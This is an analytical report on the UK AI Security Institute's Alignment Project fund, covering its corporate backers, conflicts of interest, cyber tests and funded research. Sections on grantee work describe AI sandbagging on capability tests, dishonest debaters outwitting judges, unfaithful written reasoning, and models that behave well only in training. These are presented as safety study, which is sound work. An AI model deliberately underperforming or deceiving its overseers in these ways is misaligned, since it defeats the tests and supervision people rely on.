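OpenAI has explained at length why it pays outsiders to study alignment, but Microsoft has given no reasons for its own contribution. The main objection to the arrangement is that both companies now help pay for a programme at AISI, which also tests their models. No public evidence shows that their money has changed which projects AISI funds or what it publishes. But outsiders can't rule this out, because AISI has released too little about how it chose the projects.

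### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI bases its argument on a division of labour. In its February statement, it wrote that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Much of its own work is on methods that should keep pace as models become more capable. It also learns from what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and strengthening the safeguards as it goes.

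OpenAI thinks the companies have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. A mathematician trying to prove that one AI system can reliably check another's work needs a salary more than a data centre. OpenAI mentions complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography as fields the fund covers. It also argues that alignment research needs outside teams to test different assumptions.

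OpenAI thinks this research matters most if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems, which it accepts could happen. It also accepts that progress in AI might change the alignment problem itself. The companies' efforts could then all fail for the same reason, so OpenAI wants some research to be "uncorrelated" with its own.

Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of finding a method that works on much more powerful systems. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67% if their approaches are unrelated, but only 20% if all five rely on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together. Real research falls somewhere in between, but a sixth team that shared OpenAI's assumptions would add less than one that didn't.

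This is a good argument for paying outsiders and for not directing their work. If OpenAI steered the fund towards its own ideas, it would be paying for more of the thinking it already has.

The argument for a division of labour is less convincing. OpenAI writes that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that depends on frontier models, but one reason is that OpenAI and its competitors decide who gets access to them. Because outsiders have no product to defend, they are well suited to checking whether a company's safety methods work as well as the company believes, but they can't do this properly without access. OpenAI's statement doesn't discuss this kind of research. Some grantees may still do it, because the fund offers credits for using companies' models.

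OpenAI also said it gave the money to AISI because the institute already had other backers, a grant round under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and because, as a government body, it had a mandate to work on serious AI risks. OpenAI probably had another reason that it didn't mention. People can easily dismiss safety research as public relations if an AI company both pays for it and picks the projects, but they have less reason to if a government institute picks them.

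### Microsoft's later statements

Microsoft's later publications give some idea of why it might support alignment research, but they can't show what it was thinking in February.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post introducing its yearly transparency report, links the company's work on responsible AI to society's rising expectations. In the report, Microsoft says it has formed an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One stated aim is to expand research on the most important risks. Microsoft therefore seems to agree with OpenAI that outside researchers are useful, although red-teaming mostly finds faults in existing systems and the Alignment Project is more concerned with future ones.

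The clearest link to alignment came in September 2026, when Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability and independence, according to the education technology magazine THE Journal. It requires a model to let people shut it down, and to give up on a task if it can only finish by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models.

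Writing such a code is much easier than training a model that always follows it, including in situations nobody tested. Alignment researchers are trying to solve that problem, so Microsoft has an obvious practical interest in their work. This is probably the best reason anyone could give on Microsoft's behalf, but it is an inference from a document Microsoft published seven months after its pledge.

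### The objection to company money

AISI tests the companies' models and tells the government how dangerous they are. Ideally, it would have no reason to please those companies, but it has several:

- It needs their cooperation. AISI advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and only the developers can give it access to models they haven't released.
- OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project.
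- The British government is a customer. In a 2025 statement on its partnership with the government, OpenAI mentioned a government chatbot, built on its technology, that gives thousands of small businesses advice on rules and support. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reports that OpenAI's models also power many of the tools in "Humphrey", a set of AI tools for speeding up policy work.
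- The government wants investment, and OpenAI, which had over 100 staff in London, said alongside the partnership that it planned to expand in Britain.

AISI could become less independent even if nobody makes a corrupt deal. Suppose its staff find a way around a model's safeguards a week before the company releases the model. They could publish at once or wait until the company has fixed the problem. Criminals could use the finding, which is a good reason to wait, but waiting also suits the company. Outsiders, and perhaps the staff themselves, would struggle to tell which reason had decided the matter.

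The grant is probably the weakest of these ties. Without OpenAI's money, AISI would have funded about 12 fewer projects of average size, but it would still have depended on the company for access to unreleased models, which it needs for an important part of its main job. The grant does give AISI one more reason to keep OpenAI happy, and AISI could have avoided it more easily than the other ties.

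A second complaint is that the companies are buying a good reputation cheaply. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the whole £27 million a "rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the backers were taking the effort. The government named OpenAI first in its headline, though the company's $7.5 million grant was less than a thousandth of 1% of the $850 billion at which a deal it was close to would value it.

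The complaint is fair as a comment on the companies' priorities, but it has little bearing on the research. A proof about AI oversight is just as useful if the company that paid for it mainly wanted good publicity. The publicity could do harm if it made ministers or the public less demanding of the companies, but there seems to be no evidence on whether it has.

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud computing company Civo, welcomed the project but warned against relying on "foreign-owned tech giants", as Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported. He argued that safety also depends on where data is stored and who owns the infrastructure. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so it would gain if the government took this advice.

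Boost's point is mostly about control over national data, which alignment research rarely involves. It applies more narrowly to the fund, because Amazon supplies cloud computing for the grantees' experiments. A grantee whose project depended on it might have to start again elsewhere if Amazon withdrew, though theorists would hardly be affected. The government's own dependence on OpenAI's models seems more serious, because moving public services to another supplier would take time and money.

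### What research on industry funding has found

The best evidence on how company money affects research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without company sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They looked no worse than the others on standard checks of research quality. This suggests that expert reviewers can miss the effect of sponsorship, which may come from choices such as which treatment to compare the product with.

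Company money can also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly on medicine and health, and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Studies of internal company documents also showed that some industries deliberately funded research on topics that supported their legal and political positions.

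There is less evidence on AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at computer science departments at four leading universities and found that most of the academics whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common such funding is, but not whether it changed anyone's work.

Some alignment researchers have similar concerns about their own field. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *An alignment journal coming soon*, someone asked what would happen if AI companies offered to support the new journal because they expected it to raise the prestige of work they favoured. A participant thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit. The journal would at least need to disclose which authors worked for the companies and have conflict-of-interest rules for its editors and reviewers.

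Company funding is probably less of a danger to the Alignment Project's results than the medical findings suggest. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product, and can lose a lot of money if the trial fails. OpenAI and Microsoft did not design the fund's projects, a government institute acts as an intermediary between them and the researchers, and few mathematical proofs reflect well or badly on a particular product.

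It is harder to rule out that the companies' money influences which topics researchers study. An AI company might prefer research that helps sales by making its models more obedient over research suggesting that nobody can yet build more powerful models safely. The fund's two central questions fit the first kind better: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Neither question covers whether companies should build these systems at all.

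However, AISI set those questions in July 2025, more than six months before OpenAI and Microsoft joined. AISI's web page for the fund, *Our priority research areas*, had the same two questions in 2026, between funding rounds. So the two companies did not get the central questions changed. Anthropic and Amazon were already backers when AISI first published the questions, so this comparison can't rule out influence from them. The questions may also simply reflect what alignment researchers study. AISI did accept proposals on governance and policy if they fitted its priorities.

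### How AISI chose the projects

The dates fit OpenAI's assurance that its grant did not influence the selection. Researchers had to submit first applications by 10 September 2025 and full proposals by 15 October, and AISI planned to decide in November. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, so the grant probably had little effect on who applied or what they proposed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave backers more discretion than OpenAI's statement suggests. In its guidance, AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that final funding decisions would follow from the reviews. It added that only "certain funders" might use extra scoring, but did not say which ones or how much their scores would count.

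These rules are consistent with OpenAI's assurance, because a backer can have the right to score proposals without using it, and OpenAI may have joined too late to use it anyway. But the assurance covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon were backers throughout the selection, so they may have been among the funders that could score proposals. Microsoft has made no public statement about its role. Some backers can also legitimately restrict their money, as Canada did.

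It's also unclear how AISI picked the additional projects that OpenAI's money made possible. OpenAI had no influence if AISI had ranked all the proposals and went further down its list, but a lot if OpenAI itself chose among the remaining proposals. OpenAI's statement fits the first possibility much better. AISI could settle the question by stating which backers paid for which grants.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some safeguards against favouritism by its own staff. It assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helped improve the proposal. AISI told applicants in its answers to their questions that sponsors would not sit on the final assessment panel, so that they could not argue for proposals they had worked on. A separate Selection Board Panel would make the funding decisions. In February AISI wrote that expert reviewers and a "moderation board"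 had assessed the full proposals. This board may be the Selection Board Panel under another name. AISI doesn't appear to have named the members of any of these groups.

AISI gave applicants only one sentence on conflicts of interest, saying it would consider them from the first quality review onwards "to ensure fair assessment". It did not define a conflict or explain whether a reviewer with one would have to declare it, leave the room or withdraw from the round. AISI may well have more detailed internal rules, as government departments usually do for grants. Other organisations in the field have been more open. For example, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes some of the rules followed by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation.

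Grantees also have no general guarantee that they can publish. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that they should check a funder's requirements before releasing results. It expected ordinary grant rules to apply in most cases, with extra limits mainly for companies that had taken venture capital, so the restrictions may affect few projects. But a promise that no backer can delay or veto a paper would much better protect a researcher who discovers something embarrassing about a backer.

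The ownership rules are better for researchers. Grantees keep the rights to what they develop and give the Alignment Project a non-exclusive licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others. Backers might get access to the results this way, but the licence would not let them stop anyone else from getting them.

### The advisory board

At least three of the fund's seven advisers have connections that could give them, or an organisation they work with, a stake in the fund's decisions.

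Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When the fund began in July 2025, Transformer described Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. The connection mattered less then because OpenAI was not yet a backer. After OpenAI joined, the UK AI Security Institute kept Kolter on its list of advisers and mentioned only the university post.

Yoshua Bengio, who is on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s list of advisers, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first 60 grants. The list gives his posts at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, but leaves out LawZero. When AISI announced the grants, it presented LawZero's project as the first of three examples and named Bengio as the founder, but did not explain what part, if any, he had played in the grant round.

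Sydney Levine is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. The company does not back the fund, but it has a research agreement with AISI and competes with several companies that do.

How much these connections matter depends on what the advisers do. AISI says they "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, while Computer Weekly described the advisory board as leading it. AISI's description is more likely to be accurate, since AISI appointed the board. Its guidance and its answers to applicants describe no role for advisers in choosing projects. But the reviewers and the members of the separate board are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether any advisers were among them.

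Kolter's position is a modest concern if the advisers only guide the fund's direction. One adviser among seven can't do much to steer a research programme, and the others include academics with no listed connection to an AI company. Kolter could still influence which fields AISI considers promising, and readers of the website would not learn of his link to OpenAI there.

Bengio's position raises a different problem, because the possible beneficiary is his own organisation and not a company. An adviser who helps set a fund's priorities understands them better than most applicants do. Even if Bengio took no part in the decision, the reviewers would have known whose organisation they were assessing, and many people in the field admire his work. But LawZero might well have won a grant from any panel. Alignment is also a small field, so if AISI excluded every organisation linked to an adviser,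 it would have to give up either some of its best advisers or some of its best applicants.

LawZero's grant is also mild evidence that the companies do not control the fund. LawZero is trying to develop AI that acts less on its own initiative, while OpenAI and its competitors are building systems that act more independently. If the companies controlled the fund, it probably would not have chosen this project as its first example.

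AISI could easily address most of these concerns by adding Kolter's and Bengio's other roles to its website and stating, if it is true, that advisers do not assess proposals.

### AISI's findings about its backers' models

AISI's record as a tester is some evidence of whether company money affects its judgement. In 2026 it published striking results about models from two backers. That April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

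On 1 December AISI published results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

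These results show that AISI will publish alarming facts about a backer's products. OpenAI's grant, made less than ten months earlier, did not stop it from reporting dangerous capabilities.

But OpenAI may not have minded the findings. It had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and AISI's results supported that rating. Some customers will also see a report that a model can break into a well-defended network as proof of how capable it is.

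AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says in its abstract that the results don't reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. Switching them off was reasonable, because AISI wanted to measure what the models can do. But it means the report doesn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and a failure there would have been more awkward for the company.

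The timing is also inconclusive. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and AISI published its findings roughly two weeks after that. AISI may have needed the time to analyse the data and write the report, but a critic could reply that a warning is most useful before a launch. Judging between these views would require knowing when AISI gave OpenAI the results and whether OpenAI had any say over the publication date.

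A better test would be a case in which AISI publicly contradicted a backer. For example, OpenAI might announce that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with hacking, and AISI might report that its staff got past them in an afternoon. Neither the April report nor the December one is such a case.

AISI's reports are also only indirect evidence about the fund, because its cyber team wrote the December report, while its alignment team supports the grantees. One team could be bolder than the other, although both work for the same chief executive.

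### What would show influence

If a backer did influence the fund, the evidence would depend on how it did so. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Possible influence | Evidence that would reveal it | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| A backer promotes or blocks particular projects | Its scores, compared with those of the independent panel | No scores; a list of winners |
| The fund moves towards topics that backers prefer | A different mix of projects after a backer joins | Research priorities and first-round projects |
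| A backer delays or softens a grantee's results | Requests for changes, or finished projects with no published results | A list of projects; no standard terms on publication |
| AISI treats backers' models more gently | Longer delays or milder wording than for similar findings about other companies | AISI's reports on some models |
| Researchers avoid topics that might offend a backer | Interviews or anonymous surveys of applicants | Nothing |

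The last kind of influence would be the hardest to detect, because it leaves no rejected proposal or altered paper. A researcher who wants to study failures in Microsoft's products might see Microsoft's name on the fund's website and apply elsewhere. Microsoft would have done nothing wrong, and might not object to the project.

The fourth is the easiest for outsiders to study, because AISI also tests models from companies that don't back the fund. It has compared the hacking abilities of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of leading closed models, and it expects to test other companies' frontier models on networks like Zero Energy. Researchers could then compare how quickly and bluntly it reports on each company. They would need many reports, because the models also differ in how dangerous they are.

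A change in topics would be easiest to see by comparing a second round with the first, because researchers applied to the first before OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. But AISI no longer expected to hold a second round in 2026, so nobody can make that comparison yet.

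## Whether the fund is large enough, and what it has paid for

Alignment is a small field, and supporters of the Alignment Project can argue that modest grants will bring in economists, physicists and mathematicians who would otherwise never have worked on it. Critics can reply that £27 million is too little, and reaches researchers too slowly, to matter much when companies are improving AI so fast.

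Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, has given reasons for both views. *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving's farewell post, argued, much as OpenAI had, that independent groups might find strategies that safety teams inside AI companies overlook, which is a reason to spread money widely. But Irving left to co-found Resolution, a non-profit whose first grant is more than four times the size of the fund. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within two to three years, when many of the fund's projects will barely have finished.

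### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They first submitted a short expression of interest, and AISI invited the best to write a full proposal.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | – | – |
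| Full proposals invited | 101 | Under 13% | Under 13% |
| Projects funded | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |

Most applicants therefore failed at the first stage, where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether the work could lead to action. AISI's grant listing scheduled one week for this, from 10 to 17 September 2025. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take ten people a full working week. If AISI kept to the timetable, it may have missed some good ideas from people who didn't yet know how to present them to alignment researchers. That would be a particular problem for a fund meant to attract newcomers.

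The winners work in only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Interest in the fund came from 42 countries, though 60 projects could not have covered them all evenly.

The best evidence of unmet demand is a social media post from 27 November 2025, in which Irving (2025) wrote that about 100 of the applications were "very promising" and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. Adding that shortfall to the original £15 million gives a target of £28 million to £32 million. The backers who joined in February closed most of the gap by bringing the fund to £27 million.

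AISI still turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. At the average grant of £450,000, funding them all would have cost about £18 million more. But Irving's figures imply only about £300,000 for each promising proposal. Either the winners asked for more than the others, or Irving never expected to fund all 100. AISI hasn't published how many of the 41 it rejected for lack of money and how many because reviewers found problems. Irving was also looking for donors at the time, so he had a reason to describe the applications generously.

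The 700 or so applicants who failed at the first stage are much weaker evidence. An expression of interest takes little effort to write, and a grant of up to £1 million is attractive to almost any academic. Some applicants probably just described their existing work as alignment research. But researchers had only six weeks to apply, mostly in August, when many academics are away, so some good ones will have missed the deadline or never heard of the fund.

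### Scientist AI: one component proposes, another checks

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. LawZero wants the system to be safe by design, so that people don't have to correct a dangerous one afterwards.

Part of the work concerns what a model learns from the web. The UK AI Security Institute describes a "contextualization" system that tracks the source of a text and how trustworthy it is. A model trained on an advertisement for vitamin pills might learn that the pills cure colds, while Scientist AI should learn only that a company selling the pills said so. The same approach might stop a model from adopting the lies and manipulation in the human conversations it is trained on.

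The other part divides the reasoning between two components. Suppose a hospital asks why a treatment failed. One component suggests that the dose was too low and explains why, and the other checks whether the evidence supports this. They communicate in ordinary language, so people can read the exchange. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own, because a checker with no goals would have no reason to deceive anyone.

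The checker might still miss a bad argument. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by giving an argument so complicated that the honest opponent suspected a mistake but couldn't find it. Irving thinks the same could happen whenever AI systems supervise each other on questions too hard for people, and he knows of no good solution. Resolution puts Scientist AI in this group of methods.

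Irving also doubts that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Models often generate a guess first and then a convincing justification for it, as people do. This matters less for Scientist AI than for an ordinary chatbot, because the checker can reject a poor justification regardless of how the other component reached its conclusion. But people who read the exchange still may not learn why the system proposed one hypothesis and not another.

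### Incentives, and what an AI may remember

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which credits an Alignment Project grant, applies an approach from economics to AI systems. Economists have long studied how to get good results from people who have their own aims and know things that others don't. An auctioneer, for instance, can get a good price without understanding how the bidders' brains work.

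One of their applications is sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. They assume that a system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more. The people in charge see the test result and then decide what the system may do.

To see why the result matters, suppose an AI system orders stock for a warehouse. The warehouse needs 100 units in three weeks out of four and 140 in the other. The system has each week's figure, but the manager doesn't. As in the paper, the manager's loss is the square of the error, so ordering 10 units too many gives a loss of 100. Without a limit, one kind of system always orders 5 units too many, and another always orders 20 too many. The manager can leave the system free or limit every order to 110 units.

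| Kind of system | Average loss if free | Average loss with a limit of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 5 too many | 25 | About 244 |
| Wants 20 too many | 400 | 300 |

The manager should therefore leave the slightly biased system free and limit the strongly biased one. But the manager can test only ability, not bias.

If the more capable systems are also the less biased ones, the manager can simply give freedom to any system that passes a hard test. A capable system has an incentive to do its best because passing earns it freedom, while a weak one can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the manager then does as well as someone who knew each system's ability and bias from the start.

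If the more capable systems are also the more biased ones, the manager wants to limit the systems that pass the test. A capable system then has a reason to fail deliberately, and the manager learns nothing from the test. The best the designer can do is set the same limits for every system. Both results assume that ability and bias vary together closely enough to be treated as one quantity.

AI companies already use test results to decide how widely to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The paper gives a reason to worry about this practice, because the tests are least informative when capable systems are the most misaligned. The paper doesn't establish whether companies face that situation. Finding out would take experiments on real models.

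Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak AI system that supervises a stronger one. In their model, people can get exactly the behaviour they want, even without knowing the supervisor's own bias, by carefully choosing which reward schemes the supervisor may pick from. This is encouraging, but the supervisor must be able to see the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, and Irving's doubts about written reasoning apply here too. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified" and hope it will lead to experiments.

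The grant also covers what the UK AI Security Institute calls "memory design", which none of the paper's five examples addresses. Developers can choose what an AI system remembers, which nobody can do with a person. For example, a tester could leave a system alone with a password it isn't supposed to use, erase its memory of the test, and repeat this a hundred times with small changes. A person would soon realise what was happening, but the system would respond to each test as if it were the first. Letting a system keep its memories could also be useful, since one that remembers being caught might behave better next time.

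### Energy Conserving Descent

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford University, have a grant to study a more predictable way of training AI. During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its "loss", a measure of how wrong its answers are. Many sets of parameters may give a similarly low loss, and it is hard to predict which set today's optimisers will find.

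A common optimiser works roughly like a ball rolling into a valley, where height represents the loss. Friction slows the ball until it stops near the bottom. Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, has no friction. The ball gets heavier as the loss falls, and because its total energy stays the same, it slows down. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, give its speed as:

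speed² = E × (F − F₀)^η

Here F is the current loss, F₀ is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, and E is the energy, which stays constant. The researcher chooses the exponent η (eta), which must be at least 1. With E = 1, F₀ = 0 and η = 2, the speed equals the loss. The ball moves at speed 4 where the loss is 4 and at speed 0.1 where the loss is 0.1, so it spends more time near good solutions.

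The theory also predicts where the ball is likely to be after it has moved around for long enough. For a model with n parameters, the chance of finding it in a small region of a given size is proportional to:

(F − F₀)^(−ηn/2)

In a toy model with 10 parameters and η still 2, the exponent is −10, so a region where the loss is 1 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as an equally large region where the loss is 2. The formula holds only if the motion is chaotic enough to explore the possibilities thoroughly, so ECD includes small random changes of direction.

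It is unclear how this would make AI safer. The formula depends only on the loss, so two regions of equal size and equal loss are equally likely, even if one contains aligned models and the other contains models that only behave well during training. To favour the aligned models, researchers would have to find a loss that differs between the two kinds of model or show that the aligned ones occupy more space. The grant will pay for work on whether ECD can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions", which is the hardest and most important part of the project.

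Silverstein's team first had to make ECD work on transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) explains why ECD had done badly on them. Some of a transformer's parameters can rotate together without changing its output. Because of this symmetry, ECD can waste energy on the rotation, a bit like a marble circling a bowl instead of rolling to the bottom. The team broke the symmetry by adding random numbers to part of the model during training, which gave it a preferred direction.

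They tested this on a model with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. ECD's best loss fell from 3.93 to 3.35, close to the 3.33 achieved by SOAP, a more complicated optimiser that uses more memory. But when they changed another component of the model to a more common design, the improvement was only about 0.03. The models' scores on logic puzzles rose by about five percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant.

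The paper came out less than three weeks before AISI announced its grants and does not credit the fund. It shows the earlier work the Stanford project is building on, not what the grant has achieved. It also does not test alignment.

### A test of alignment midtraining

Another paper that credits the fund tests alignment midtraining, a safety method that has attracted a lot of interest. Developers take a model that has learned from ordinary text, train it on many documents about how an AI system should behave, and then teach it to do tasks. They hope it will apply the principles in situations that the later training never covered.

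In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried this with an invented job in which a model chooses which of five trading ships to send on a route. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then saw 8,192 examples of the job in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

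When the researchers later made the motives conflict, the models trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. But the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the difference.

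The models also had trouble with rules they had read about but never practised. Even when every example followed the charter, the larger of two models obeyed two such rules only 53% of the time, though that compared with 19% for a version that had never read the charter.

Real training data probably contains many examples that conflict with a company's stated principles, such as a program that passes its tests by cheating. If midtraining is as fragile in practice as in this experiment, a few such examples could undo it. But the job in the experiment was artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than those they have published.

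The study is a good example of what independent researchers can do without a company's permission, since the team used models that anyone can download. It also reports an unwelcome result about a method some companies may rely on, which is mild evidence that company money has not made grantees timid. One economic theory paper and one set of experiments would be a small return on £27 million, but most projects had been running for well under a year when these papers appeared in September 2026. Other grantees may take longer to publish.

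### The second round that didn't open

By August, the UK AI Security Institute thought the second round promised for the summer was unlikely to go ahead in 2026. Its notice on the fund's website directed researchers to the institute's general grants page for other academic programmes, without naming one or giving a budget.

AISI gave no reason in the notice. The simplest explanation is that the first round had used up the £27 million, so a second round would have needed new pledges.

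AISI had also lost some of the people who ran the fund. Resolution's founders include Irving and two other members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of the team's researchers were due to join them. The team had reviewed the applications and advises the grantees. With fewer staff, AISI might reasonably have chosen to look after 60 existing projects instead of taking on more. This is a guess based on the timing, and the departures may have had nothing to do with the decision.

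A second round in 2026 is now practically impossible. AISI planned 14 weeks between opening the first round and making its earliest decisions, so even if it opened another in early December, it could not award money before the new year.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed $108 million to Resolution and will add $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The total is about £119 million at the exchange rate the British government used for OpenAI's grant, or 4.4 times the Alignment Project's fund. The committed $108 million alone is about three times the fund.

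Irving, who is Resolution's chief scientist, left AISI to move back to California for family reasons and planned to keep advising the institute. The departure was therefore not a protest against AISI or the size of its fund. In a farewell post, Irving encouraged other senior researchers to apply for the job.

Resolution's plan differs from the fund's, though. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AISI team had bet on "field building", or bringing more people into alignment research. Resolution also wants good researchers, but it will spend heavily on AI systems that do much of the research. It plans to concentrate on theory partly because a computer can often check a proof, whereas judging a vague research idea takes experience. Frontier models can already prove difficult theorems, so the plan is much more realistic than when the fund opened in July 2025.

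Resolution also argues that researchers make faster progress when they work together. If superintelligence is three years away and separate groups exchange ideas every six months, they get only six chances to build on each other's work. People in the same building could do so every day. The fund's 60 projects are spread across eight countries, which puts them at a disadvantage.

However, Resolution's founders have an interest in arguing for large organisations, since they run one and hope to raise at least ten times their initial target if the early work succeeds. They admit that automated research may not work in time. AI systems make mistakes, and some will be hard to find when people rely on judgement instead of proof. The founders also say that none of their research bets is very likely to succeed on its own, which is a reason to fund other people's ideas too.

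### How £27 million compares

Other funders have been giving larger grants too. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the Resolution grant is its largest ever for AI safety, and that most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks came in the same calendar year. A single safety research organisation, FAR.AI, secured commitments of more than $30 million (about £22 million) in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project.

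The fund looks far smaller against spending on AI as a whole. Quinn had trillions of dollars in mind, and £27 million is less than 0.004% of just one trillion. But much of that money buys chips and data centres, so a fairer comparison would be with what the companies spend on alignment. OpenAI says only that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, which isn't enough to calculate the ratio.

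Academic research is also cheap. If £22 million of the fund is money and the rest is computing credits, and a university researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the fund would pay for 110 people for two years. Resolution has a far larger budget but hopes to have only 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, because it pays well above academic salaries and needs a lot of computing power. If the main aim is to get more people thinking about alignment, the fund may be better value.

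It may also ease the shortage of experienced researchers, which larger grants could make worse. Resolution acknowledges this shortage, that its own recruiting may be adding to it, and that it doesn't plan to train people early in their careers. If every funder competes for the same few hundred specialists, extra money will mostly raise their salaries. Funding an economist like Bergemann or a physicist like Silverstein adds researchers to the field.

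The fund's slowness is harder to defend. It announced the winners nearly seven months after its launch, while Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after first talking to Resolution. The comparison is a little unfair, since AISI had to consider over 800 applications from people it mostly didn't know, and Coefficient Giving was judging one team with a long record. AISI also seems to have spent part of the time looking for money. It had planned to decide by 19 November, and Irving was still appealing for donors a week later.

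How much the delay matters depends on when much more powerful AI arrives. The fund's two-year projects are due to produce results in early 2028. If Irving's estimate of two to three years is right, those results will come just before or just after superintelligence, leaving little time to use them. Irving accepts that it could take ten years, in which case a delay of a few months would make little difference and a larger field would be very valuable.

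On either timescale, stopping after one round is probably a bigger weakness than the size of the fund. Over ten years, newcomers would need further grants to stay in the field, since an economist whose grant ends in 2028, for example, can easily go back to studying auctions. Over only two or three years, AISI would need to give more money quickly to the projects that are going well.

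## Where the announcement sits in UK AI security strategy

Britain has so far relied more on expert institutions than on AI laws to manage the dangers of advanced AI, and the Alignment Project is a small part of that strategy. The largest part is AISI, which had a planned budget of £60 million a year before ministers promised it much more in October 2026.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, defended this approach with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate to enforce them. Narayan concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. But AISI is in a weaker position than the inspectors, who could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach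 Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. Its original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI altogether.

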